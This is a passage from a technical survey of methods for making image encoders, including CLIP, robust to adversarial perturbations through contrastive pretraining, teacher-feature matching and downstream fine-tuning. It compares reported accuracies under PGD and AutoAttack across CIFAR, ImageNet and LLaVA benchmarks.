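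Augmentation is probably one reason the frozen features lag, and the contrastive loss is probably another, because it treats every other photograph in the batch as a negative, even if it shows the same kind of object. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about 51 of the other 511 belong to the same class as any given image, so roughly 100 of its 1,022 negative views are false negatives. The encoder has to push these views away from the image's own and keep them apart under attack, although a later classifier doesn't need to distinguish them.

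The loss also spreads the features of all images widely, which makes it harder to keep the encoder insensitive to small perturbations. A supervised encoder can map a whole class to nearly the same point, so its features barely change between images of that class. A contrastive encoder has to give each of those images its own position, so its features have to change over the same stretch of input space. Images are usually much farther apart than 8/255, so this does not force the encoder to be fragile, but it is harder for a small network than classification would be.

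No experiment in these studies isolates the effect of the false negatives. The pseudo-label stage is consistent with the explanation, because it trains the extractor to tell groups of photographs apart instead of individual photographs, and it improved ACL by 5.6 points in a few epochs. Luo and colleagues give the same mismatch between tasks as their reason for adding the stage.

### A penalty with a bound on the downstream loss

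RoCL and its successors make the encoder robust against attacks on the contrastive loss, but they come with no proof about the loss of a later classifier. Nguyen, Lim and Torr give one in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*. Their penalty, Urkle, acts directly on the features, without a projection head.

An encoder could satisfy a penalty on the plain distance $\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$ just by shrinking its features. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by making the features random. For each image the encoder outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every feature, and the head receives a sample $z$ from the corresponding normal distribution, $p(z|x)$. They compare the distributions for the clean and the attacked image with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If both have the same standard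 deviation $\sigma$ for every feature, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu(x)-\mu(x+\delta)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The penalty measures displacement in units of the noise, so it stays the same when every feature, and therefore the noise, is multiplied by 10. This avoids the AS score's problem of scale. The encoder could still lower the penalty by increasing the noise alone, but that would obscure the information that the self-supervised task needs.

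Suppose that the loss of a later classifier $\hat p(y|z)$ is never negative and never exceeds $M$. Then, for any labelling of the images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L} + \frac{M}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x+\delta)\big]\Big]}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss that the user minimises when training the head on clean images, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the expected loss under attack. The inequality follows from standard facts:

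1. The classifier averages its predictions over samples of $z$. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average loss over the samples.
2. An attack changes the distribution of $z$. Since the loss lies between 0 and $M$, its average can rise by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
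3. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.
4. As in the proof for the AS score, the maximum covers the perturbation that hurts the classifier most. Averaging over images inside the square root instead of outside can only increase the result.

Only $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the labels, so pretraining can reduce the second term before anyone has chosen a task. The proof covers any head, linear or not, whose loss stays below $M$. A user can ensure this by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the predicted probabilities, so that no class has probability below $e^{-M}$. With $C$ classes this requires $M \ge \ln C$, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

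The bound is useful only when the KL term is very small. With ten classes and $M=3$, a KL term of 1 adds 2.1 to the loss, nearly as much as the total loss of a classifier that guesses at random. Adding only about 0.2 requires a KL term of about 0.01, which means the attacker can move the mean feature vector by at most 0.14 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single feature. The proof also assumes that the downstream images come from the same distribution as the pretraining images, so "any task" means any task on that distribution. A small KL term on ImageNet, like a low AS score there, does not guarantee robustness on pictures of clothing.

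During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that maximises the KL term for each view. The method adds this term to the SimCLR loss and also uses the attacked images as extra matching views. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a head trained on clean images, it reached 82.31% clean accuracy, 42.56% under PGD at 8/255 and 14.29% at 16/255. RoCL reached 83.71%, 40.27% and 9.55%. Both had lower accuracy than supervised TRADES at 8/255.

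These figures were measured with PGD and may be optimistic, since RoCL's accuracy is much lower under AutoAttack. The features are also random, so an attack has to average its gradients over many samples of $z$. A search that follows a single noisy sample can fail even when adversarial examples exist.

Pushing the KL term too low would also reduce clean accuracy. If two images from different classes are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both. The penalty then pulls the features of both images towards those of the midpoint, and the head can no longer separate them. Nguyen and colleagues use this case to explain the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

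### When labels are scarce

Label-free pretraining has its clearest advantage when labels are few, because supervised adversarial training needs many. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with 1,000 labels. Accuracy under PGD fell to 15.26% for supervised adversarial training and 15.92% for TRADES. RoCL still reached 34.44% and Urkle 37.56%, since both had learned their features from all 50,000 images and used the labels only to train the head.

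Results under the stronger attack are similar on STL-10, where most of the training images have no labels. Luo and colleagues measured 47.21% AutoAttack accuracy for DynACL++ and 29.21% for supervised adversarial training. DynACL++ also had higher clean accuracy, 70.93% against 49.38%.

ACL can give better results if the user trains the whole network. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained encoder on 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, used it to label the remaining images, and then ran adversarial training on all the images. The resulting network had 75.66% clean accuracy and 50.67% accuracy under PGD, within about a point of what the same procedure achieved with 10% of the labels. An earlier semi-supervised method without pretraining dropped to 41.88% and 30.46%. Most of this difference comes from the quality of the guessed labels, of which 86.73% were correct with ACL and 37.67% without pretraining.

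### Training cost and larger datasets

Adversarial contrastive pretraining takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues trained ACL for 1,000 epochs with five PGD steps per update. Its dual stream needs 14 passes through the network per image, ten to build the two perturbed views and four for the update, while SimCLR needs two. Supervised adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight passes per image and, in Luo and colleagues' runs, began to lose robust accuracy after about 100 epochs. Training ACL for 1,000 epochs therefore takes about 17 times as many passes as supervised adversarial training for 100.

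Pretraining on CIFAR-10 is still manageable on a single consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090), taking 32.7 hours with ACL, 105.0 with AdvCL, 29.4 with DynACL and 30.3 with DynACL++. DynACL was still improving after 2,000 epochs, whereas supervised adversarial training eventually lost 12 points of robust accuracy to overfitting when it continued far beyond its best epoch. DeACL, which starts from an ordinary pretrained encoder, avoids running the contrastive task and the attack together.

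ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, each with many more pixels. To save computation, Nguyen and colleagues cut training from 2,000 epochs to 200. They also used a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one for CIFAR-10. In their results, which they call preliminary, a ResNet-50 trained with RoCL had 52.46% clean accuracy and 23.19% under PGD, and one trained with Urkle had 51.19% and 25.69%. Ordinary SimCLR features from the same architecture gave 69.3% clean accuracy, so the robust encoders were 17 to 18 points less accurate on clean images and only partly protected against small perturbations.

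## Can an existing feature extractor be made robust by holding it to its own clean features?

Adversarial contrastive pretraining usually starts from an untrained network and runs for about a thousand epochs. Often a good encoder already exists and lacks only robustness, so several methods freeze a copy of it (the teacher) and train a second network (the student) to produce nearly the same features even when an attacker has altered the image. This works on small images and on CLIP, but CLIP becomes robust only to small perturbations and its clean accuracy falls.

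### The loss and what it guarantees

Write $g_0$ for the frozen teacher and $g$ for the student, which usually starts from the teacher's weights. In its simplest form, the training problem is

$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the student's features furthest from the teacher's clean features, and the training update then moves them back toward the clean features. Neither step uses labels or a linear head.

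Let $r(x)$ be the largest distance $\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2$ within the budget. The zero perturbation is also within the budget, so $\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2 \le r(x)$. By the triangle inequality, the student's own feature displacement is then at most

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2 + \|g_0(x)-g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\,r(x).$$

A small loss therefore means a small AS score. The guarantee is stronger for a head $W$ already fitted to the teacher's features, because the margin criterion then applies to the displacement from the teacher's clean features to the student's attacked ones, which is at most $r(x)$. If the image's margin under the teacher exceeds $r(x)$, the old head on the new encoder gives the same answer as before under any attack within the budget. With a margin of 1.5 and $r(x)=1$, the old head's prediction cannot change, although the student's features might move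 by as much as 2.

The same reasoning applies to a language model that takes the features as input. Those features stay within $r(x)$ of the ones it was trained on, so a user can often swap in the robust encoder without retraining anything else.

Matching the teacher also prevents collapse, because the teacher's features differ between images. The teacher's features also have a fixed scale, so the student can't lower the loss by shrinking all of its own.

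In practice the guarantee is weaker. Training lowers the average of $r(x)^2$ over the training images, so individual images can have much larger values. PGD may also miss the worst perturbation. Images unlike those in training may not benefit at all.

### DeACL separates the two kinds of training

Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning (DeACL), which Chaoning Zhang and others proposed in 2022, applied the idea to self-supervised pretraining. They argued that contrastive learning and adversarial training make conflicting demands on a network, and ran them one after the other. Addepalli and colleagues describe the two stages:

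1. Train an ordinary encoder with a contrastive method such as SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, without attacks.
2. Freeze this encoder as the teacher and train a student on adversarial examples for 100 epochs.

The student minimises

$$-\cos\big(g_0(x),g(x)\big)\;-\;\beta\,\cos\big(g(x),g(x+\delta)\big).$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a high cosine means a small distance. One term keeps the student's clean features close to the teacher's, and the other keeps its attacked features close to its clean ones. Together they limit how far the attacked features can be from the teacher's. The constant $\beta$ balances accuracy against robustness, as the weight of the smoothness term does in TRADES.

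DeACL needs less computation than ACL and DynACL because it runs attacks for 100 epochs instead of 1,000. By Addepalli and colleagues' count, DeACL takes 1,700 passes through the network per image, including 1,000 to train the teacher. ACL and DynACL take 12,000, and supervised TRADES takes 1,210. A user who already has a suitable teacher needs only the remaining 700.

On a small network, DeACL is about as robust as supervised adversarial training. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a new head trained on clean images, it had 80.05% clean accuracy and 48.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.74% and 47.60% for TRADES. The original DeACL paper used a different teacher and reported 45.31% under AutoAttack, so the choice of teacher matters. On CIFAR-100, DeACL was 7.5 points behind TRADES in clean accuracy and 1.2 points behind under attack.

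Weak attacks overstate DeACL's robustness. On CIFAR-10, DeACL seemed to beat TRADES by 3.6 points under 20-step PGD, but under the stronger AutoAttack its accuracy was almost five points lower than under PGD, compared with a drop of less than two points for TRADES.

### Why an ordinary teacher is a poor target for a large network

DeACL gains little from a larger network. Replacing ResNet-18 with WideResNet-34-10, which has 46 million parameters, four times as many, raised DeACL's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 48.15% to 48.85%. The same change raised TRADES's accuracy from 47.60% to 51.59%.

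Addepalli and colleagues blame the teacher's objective. The last layer of a contrastive teacher mostly holds features for matching views of the same photograph, while features that would help a classifier may be present but weak. A student that maximises its similarity to the teacher copies the strong features first and loses more of the weak ones.

To test this, they first trained students without attacks to copy teachers of the same architecture on CIFAR-100. A self-supervised teacher with 70.85% accuracy produced a student with 64.90%. A supervised teacher with 80.86% produced a student with 80.40%, and a deliberately weaker supervised one with 69.96% produced a student with 71.73%. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on what the teacher learned to do, not only on its accuracy.

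The pattern was similar with attacks. A student of the self-supervised teacher had 50.71% clean accuracy and 24.63% accuracy under the GAMA attack. A student of a TRADES teacher had 54.86% and 27.17%, although that teacher's clean accuracy was 11 points lower than the self-supervised teacher's.

Fragile features probably make the problem worse. If part of a teacher's feature vector depends on fine detail that an attacker can erase within the budget, the student cannot recover that detail from the attacked image. It therefore cannot match that part of the vector, however long it trains. A robust teacher's features depend less on such detail.

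### What the projection head changes

Addepalli and colleagues' method, ProFeAT, puts a projection head between the student's features and the part of the loss that copies the teacher. In the experiment without attacks, this raised the student's accuracy from 64.90% to 73.14%, above the teacher's. The average cosine similarity to the teacher's features was 0.92 for the student's projected features but only 0.19 for its unprojected features. The student could therefore satisfy the loss without making its own features resemble the teacher's. With attacks, the projection head raised clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

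This flexibility lets the student's features differ so much from the teacher's that a head fitted to the teacher's would probably fail on them, so the user has to train a new one. Linear probing trains a new head anyway, but the student can't replace the teacher in a finished system whose head is fixed.

In principle, the copying term belongs on the projections and the smoothness term on the features, since a later head reads the features. Training with this strict division failed. On CIFAR-100 it gave 59.72% clean accuracy and 1.38% under GAMA, and raising $\beta$ to 100 made the features collapse, which left 8.23% clean accuracy. ProFeAT therefore applies both terms in both places. With $h$ for the projection head,

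$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} &= -\cos\big(g_0(x),g(x)\big)-\beta\cos\big(g(x),g(x+\delta)\big),\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}} &= -\cos\big(h(g_0(x)),h(g(x))\big)-\beta\cos\big(h(g(x)),h(g(x+\delta))\big),
\end{aligned}
$$

and the student minimises the average of the two, with $\beta=8$. The head $h$ comes from the teacher's own contrastive pretraining. Teacher and student share it, and it stays frozen, because a head that both could train would let the projected features collapse.

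The attack also targets both the projections and the features. It uses PGD to find the $\delta$ that lowers the sum of two similarities, one between the student's projection of the attacked input and the teacher's projection of the clean input, and the other between the student's features for the attacked and clean inputs.

In the last change, the student gets strongly augmented images, which make the attacks more varied, while the teacher gets lightly cropped ones, which give an easier target. On CIFAR-100, DeACL had 52.90% clean and 24.66% robust accuracy. Adding only the projection head raised clean accuracy to 57.66%, and adding only the augmentation scheme raised robust accuracy to 27.13%. With all the changes, the wide network reached 61.05% clean and 27.41% robust accuracy.

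The next table compares methods on WideResNet-34-10 after Addepalli and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new head on clean images. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 85.50 → 51.59 | 59.87 → 25.72 |
| DynACL++ | 80.97 → 45.50 | 52.60 → 20.58 |
| DeACL | 83.83 → 48.85 | 52.92 → 23.82 |
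| ProFeAT | 87.62 → 51.95 | 61.08 → 26.81 |

ProFeAT beat TRADES in all four columns without using labels in pretraining, though by only 0.4 and 1.1 points under attack. On ResNet-18, it trailed TRADES in all four columns. A larger vision transformer with a teacher pretrained on ImageNet reached 65.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only 21.52% under AutoAttack, so size alone did not bring robustness here either.

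The advantage is clearer on new data. Addepalli and colleagues pretrained the wide network on CIFAR-100, froze it and fitted a head for STL-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.46% for ProFeAT, 13.49% for DeACL and 11.26% for TRADES. With CIFAR-10 pretraining, it was 31.65% for ProFeAT, 28.43% for DeACL and 30.49% for TRADES. All six accuracies are well below those on the pretraining data.

### TeCoA and FARE: two ways to make CLIP robust

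CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map images and sentences into the same feature space. In zero-shot classification, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose text features have the highest cosine similarity with the image's features. The text features act as the rows of a linear head, so each new list of class names gives a new head without any training.

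TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a head for adversarial training. Let $T$ be the matrix of text features for the class names of a labelled dataset, usually ImageNet. In the form that *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) writes out, the method solves

$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(T\,g(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

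This is standard adversarial training, except that the head $T$ is frozen and built from sentences. It constrains the features only in directions that distinguish the class names in $T$, and nothing in the loss keeps the image features near their original positions.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced FARE, which uses the teacher loss from the start of this section with the original CLIP image encoder as $g_0$. FARE needs images but no labels or text.

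The two methods also had different training recipes. The original TeCoA used a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten epochs. FARE's developers used 2/255 or 4/255 and ten steps, and found that ten steps with two epochs and a different optimiser improved TeCoA too, according to Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Both recipes are still in use. For example, *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tests its method at 1/255 with two steps and at 2/255 with ten.

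*Robust CLIP* measured how far each encoder's features are from the original CLIP's clean features on ImageNet validation images. The table gives the average loss on clean images and under attack at 4/255. The fraction after each encoder's name is its training budget.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
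| TeCoA, 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

If these are averages of squared distances, as in the FARE loss, an attack moves the original CLIP's features about 30 from their clean positions, which are the positions a downstream system was built for. Under attack, the features of the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 are about 9 from those positions. TeCoA's features are about 17 away even without an attack, so they will be unfamiliar inputs to a language model trained on CLIP's features. A user who trains a new head needs features that stay near their own clean positions, and the table does not show that TeCoA's are less stable in this way.

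*Robust CLIP* also put the encoders into LLaVA, which combines CLIP's image encoder with a language model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, which was not retrained, the FARE encoders did better than TeCoA on every benchmark, but the test covered only clean images.

### Does FARE or TeCoA give more robustness?

Two 2026 studies that retrained both methods give opposite answers. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tuned a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) on ImageNet with two PGD steps at 1/255. The table shows the tuned models' zero-shot accuracy in per cent, averaged over 14 datasets not used for tuning. PMG-AFT adds to TeCoA a penalty that keeps class probabilities near the original CLIP's, and TGA-ZSR adds one on the image regions the model attends to. AdvFLYP is Xing and colleagues' own method.

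| Method | Clean | 10-step PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03 | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 33.89 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 35.99 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP with regularisation | 55.84 | 39.15 | 37.74 |

FARE kept the most clean accuracy but was 11 points less robust than TeCoA. TGA-ZSR was the second most robust method under PGD but no more robust than the original CLIP under AutoAttack, so a weak test can make a method look more robust than it is.

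Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, found the reverse. They tuned a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) with ten PGD steps at 4/255 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with captions and object labels. They tested zero-shot classification on 11 datasets, using the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. They also placed each encoder in LLaVA, without retraining the rest, and attacked the whole system. The table gives averages for clean images and for attacks at 4/255. Captions are scored with CIDEr, and the other columns are accuracies in per cent. DAFT is their method.

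| Encoder | Classification | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 → 0.0 | 102.4 → 3.1 | 55.3 → 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 → 16.5 | 64.7 → 20.9 | 43.0 → 21.3 |
| FARE | 58.3 → 21.6 | 82.7 → 30.6 | 48.1 → 23.6 |
| DAFT | 57.4 → 23.0 | 80.8 → 32.7 | 47.5 → 24.5 |

Here FARE was more robust than TeCoA and also lost far less clean accuracy, on tasks that neither method had seen in tuning.

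The number of class names may explain part of the reversal. ImageNet has a thousand, enough to cover all 512 dimensions of the small model's feature space. COCO has 80 object categories, so their text features cover at most 80 of the larger model's 768 dimensions. TeCoA on COCO therefore restrains the features in few directions, while FARE restrains them in all directions on any dataset. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in model size, training budget and number of PGD steps, and neither varied these factors one at a time. If it is right, TeCoA needs a labelled dataset with many varied classes, and FARE is safer without one.

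### Adding captions to the teacher

DAFT (dual adversarial fine-tuning) adds a caption term to FARE's loss. For each attacked image, it compares the image's features with those of its own caption and with those of the most similar wrong caption in the batch:

$$\max\big\{0,\;\cos(\text{image},\text{wrong})-\cos(\text{image},\text{right})+0.2\big\}\;+\;0.5\,\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The caption term stops contributing once the right caption leads by 0.2. PGD maximises the same sum, so the attack targets both the match with the caption and the match with the teacher.

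Most of the robustness comes from the teacher term. At 2/255, average zero-shot accuracy was 37.7% with the teacher term alone (FARE), 33.7% with the caption term alone, and 38.9% with both. The corresponding captioning scores were 39.2, 30.1 and 41.5. Replacing the captions with object labels while keeping the teacher term lowered classification accuracy to 26.5%. So adding a good text signal to the teacher term raises scores by a point or two, but a poor one can lower accuracy by much more.

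### Fine-tuning on web images

AdvFLYP stays closer to CLIP's original training. Xing and colleagues collected one million image–caption pairs from the web and trained the image encoder to match attacked images with their own captions. The other captions in each batch of 256 serve as wrong answers, and PGD perturbs all the images in the batch jointly to disrupt this matching. The text encoder stays frozen, and training it as well lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

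The first version has no teacher, and its clean accuracy was about eight points below the original CLIP's. Xing and colleagues then added two kinds of penalty. The feature penalty keeps the student's features for attacked images close to its own clean features and to the original CLIP's features for the same attacked images. The probability penalty does the same for the matching probabilities. The feature penalty alone raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50% and left AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.01%. The probability penalty alone raised AutoAttack accuracy to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

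Keeping the features close to the originals thus preserved CLIP's existing abilities, while the robustness came mostly from the attacks on the matching task. But this feature penalty differs from FARE's loss, which compares the features of attacked images with the teacher's features for clean ones. Adding the same penalty to TeCoA improved clean and robust accuracy by about a point each.

### Borrowing predictions from another CLIP model

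The teacher can have a different architecture from the student. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) start by observing that adversarial images made for one CLIP model often fail to fool another. They call this proxy robustness, though it shows only that the perturbations transfer poorly.

The method attacks the student, a ViT-B/32, and uses a frozen teacher, a ViT-B/16, to classify the attacked images. The teacher usually still classifies them correctly, so its class probabilities are a useful target for the student. Training the student only to copy these predictions lowered its clean accuracy on new datasets, so the method adds a warm-up at a low learning rate, during which the student learns to match its predictions on attacked images to the teacher's predictions on clean ones. During the main phase, the method mixes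 the warm-up weights back into the student after each epoch.

The reported gains shrink under a stronger attack. At 1/255, the method averaged 35.16% accuracy over 16 datasets under ten-step PGD and 11.43% under AutoAttack, compared with 29.95% and 5.58% for PMG-AFT. The method's clean accuracy was 57.75%, about two points below the original CLIP's. Both methods lost at least two thirds of their PGD accuracy under AutoAttack, so PGD accuracy was a poor measure of robustness here. The PGD attack was also weaker than Xing and colleagues' version, which reduced the original CLIP's accuracy to 3.06% rather than 17.38%.

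Fu and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which uses gradients from both student and teacher. Accuracy was 42.48%, higher than the 35.16% under the attack on the student alone. They take the 42.48% as evidence of robustness, but adding the teacher's gradient only weakened the attack, because the teacher plays no part in the final prediction.

### Does closeness to CLIP limit robustness?

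Keeping the student near CLIP's features lets it work in existing systems, but it may also limit its robustness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) argue this in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. To test it in LLaVA, they replaced the image encoder with others and trained the connecting layer and language model as usual, on clean images. Their strongest encoders were trained on web-scale data to match images with text under attack, and were not trained to imitate the original CLIP.

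The table gives average captioning scores and question-answering accuracy for clean images, then under a strong combined attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.6 → 0.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5 → 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6 → 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial pretraining on web images and text | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |

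AdvXLCLIP-L scored three times as high as FARE on captioning under attack and also lost less on clean images. It is the same size as the CLIP encoder that FARE tunes, so size does not explain its lead. This weakens the case that the clean accuracy lost in fine-tuning is an unavoidable result of making a model robust.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because AdvXLCLIP-L was also trained on far more adversarial images than FARE, which is tuned briefly on ImageNet. An encoder held to CLIP's features might do better than FARE if it were trained with the same data and computation as AdvXLCLIP-L. Malik and colleagues show that a robust encoder can work with a language model without imitating CLIP, but their evidence does not establish that imitation sets a hard limit.

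They also propose a test that takes little compute and can be run before building the full system. They fit one linear map from the robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then measure zero-shot accuracy under attack with CLIP's text features as the head. Encoders trained under attack on images and text did well, and those trained only on ImageNet did poorly, which matched the encoders' later results in LLaVA.

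Adversarial training of the language model could not replace a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues applied it to LLaVA with the original CLIP, the clean captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the score under the combined attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised the attacked score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. Updating the encoder at the same time lowered the captioning score to 35.1. In a test by Addepalli and colleagues, adversarially trained heads on ordinary features failed in the same way.

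### What fine-tuning costs

Clean accuracy falls much more on some tasks than the averages suggest. After tuning on COCO at 4/255, Wang and colleagues' FARE encoder fell from 63.1% to 10.1% on EuroSAT, a ten-class set of satellite images on which guessing would give about 10%. TeCoA fell from 78.6% to 20.3% on classifying car models, where FARE still had 61.9%. In LLaVA with the FARE encoder, accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 45.3% to 26.4%. Tasks that depend on fine detail probably lose the most accuracy, as Salman and colleagues suspected of their robust ImageNet encoders.

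Tuning budgets are small, and encoders tuned at 1/255 have little protection against larger perturbations. Xing and colleagues' encoders averaged between 2.3% and 4.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Tuning at a larger budget does not easily solve the problem. When Fu and colleagues tuned TeCoA at 8/255 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 small images, clean accuracy fell to 30.14% and accuracy under PGD at the same budget was 1.35%. Their own method reached 51.15% clean accuracy and 5.73% under PGD.

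The encoder's robustness also depends on the tuning data. Xing and colleagues compared PMG-AFT, tuned on ImageNet, with AdvFLYP, tuned on web images. On ImageNet, PMG-AFT had 39.42% accuracy under PGD and AdvFLYP had 31.15%. AdvFLYP was ahead by at most 1.5 points on each of four collections that share ImageNet's classes but show them as drawings, sketches, unusual photographs or objects in odd positions. Tuning on ImageNet had fitted the encoder to ImageNet's kind of image. PMG-AFT's clean accuracy was higher than the original CLIP's on ImageNet (61.74% against 59.75%) but lower on the unusual photographs (12.32% against 29.71%).

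AdvFLYP's clean and robust accuracy both rose steadily as Xing and colleagues increased the training data to one million image–caption pairs. Tuning on too few images, or too narrow a range of them, can also produce robustness that a stronger attack removes. PMG-AFT kept 33.89% accuracy under AutoAttack after tuning on ImageNet in Xing and colleagues' study, and 5.58% after tuning on Tiny ImageNet in Fu and colleagues' study, though the two studies also differed in training settings and test datasets.

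## How should a downstream user train or protect a classifier to keep or gain robustness?

A downstream user's own training can remove nearly all of a pretrained encoder's robustness or add a good deal. The best approach depends mainly on whether a robust encoder exists for images like the user's own and whether the user has enough compute to train on adversarial examples.

### Tuning a robust encoder on clean images

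Starting from a robust encoder and training only on clean images needs the least computation. Nern and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on their two adversarially trained encoders: linear probing, full fine-tuning, and probing followed by fine-tuning. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20-step PGD, in per cent.

| Encoder and budget | New task | Probing | Fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
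|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 → 42.2 | 94.2 → 3.9 | 93.9 → 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 → 56.2 | 95.1 → 40.0 | 95.0 → 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5 → 56.8 | 90.1 → 7.5 | 89.2 → 27.1 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 → 15.8 | 98.6 → 38.4 | 98.5 → 44.5 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 → 0.0 | 95.7 → 63.5 | 95.6 → 73.9 |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2 → 85.3 | 93.9 → 85.8 | 93.9 → 85.9 |

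With the CIFAR-100 encoder, probing kept the most robustness on every task, but its clean accuracy was 11 to 23 points lower than fine-tuning's. Fine-tuning on clean images removes robustness because the loss favors any feature that predicts the label, including fragile ones, and does not limit the encoder's sensitivity to perturbations.

With the ImageNet encoder, the ranking reverses, probably because that encoder was barely robust on the enlarged CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST pictures, so freezing it preserved little robustness. Fine-tuning adapted it to the new pictures and lowered its AS score on Fashion-MNIST from 53.2 to 9.0, or to 5.1 when probing came first. On the Intel photographs, which resemble ImageNet's, all three procedures ended within a point of one another.

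The budgets also differ, and an encoder needs much less stability to withstand 1/255 than 8/255. Nern and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 encoder at 1/255, where it might also have done well. Their results therefore don't show that clean fine-tuning can make a classifier robust at the usual 8/255.

Probing before fine-tuning gives the encoder a head that already fits its features, so fine-tuning needs to change the encoder less. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this procedure gave a lower AS score in five of the six cases but higher robust accuracy in only four. The difference was large on three tasks and negligible on Intel Image with the ImageNet encoder.

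Users with small images can also enlarge them less. At 128 × 128 pixels, probing alone was more robust on CIFAR-10 than any of the three procedures at 256 × 256, though less accurate on clean images. But if the attack acted on the enlarged image, the attacker controlled four times as many pixel values at the larger size, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attacker. A fairer test would make the enlargement part of the classifier, so that the attacker could change only the original pixels.

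### Which weights to train on adversarial examples

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, studied how the results of adversarial fine-tuning depend on which weights the user trains. They compared six methods on two transformer networks, listed here from the most trained weights to the fewest:

1. Full fine-tuning trains every weight.
2. Adapter tuning inserts small trainable layers into each block of the network and freezes the rest.
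3. LoRA trains low-rank matrices that it adds to some of the frozen ones.
4. Bias tuning trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output.
5. Visual prompt tuning gives every attention layer ten extra trainable input vectors.
6. Linear probing trains only the head.

Every method except full fine-tuning is parameter-efficient, and all of them also train a new head. The encoders were trained on ImageNet, either normally or adversarially at a budget of 4/255. The table gives the Swin transformer's percentage accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255. "Caltech" is Caltech256, a set of object photographs in more than 250 classes, with 57 training images per class.

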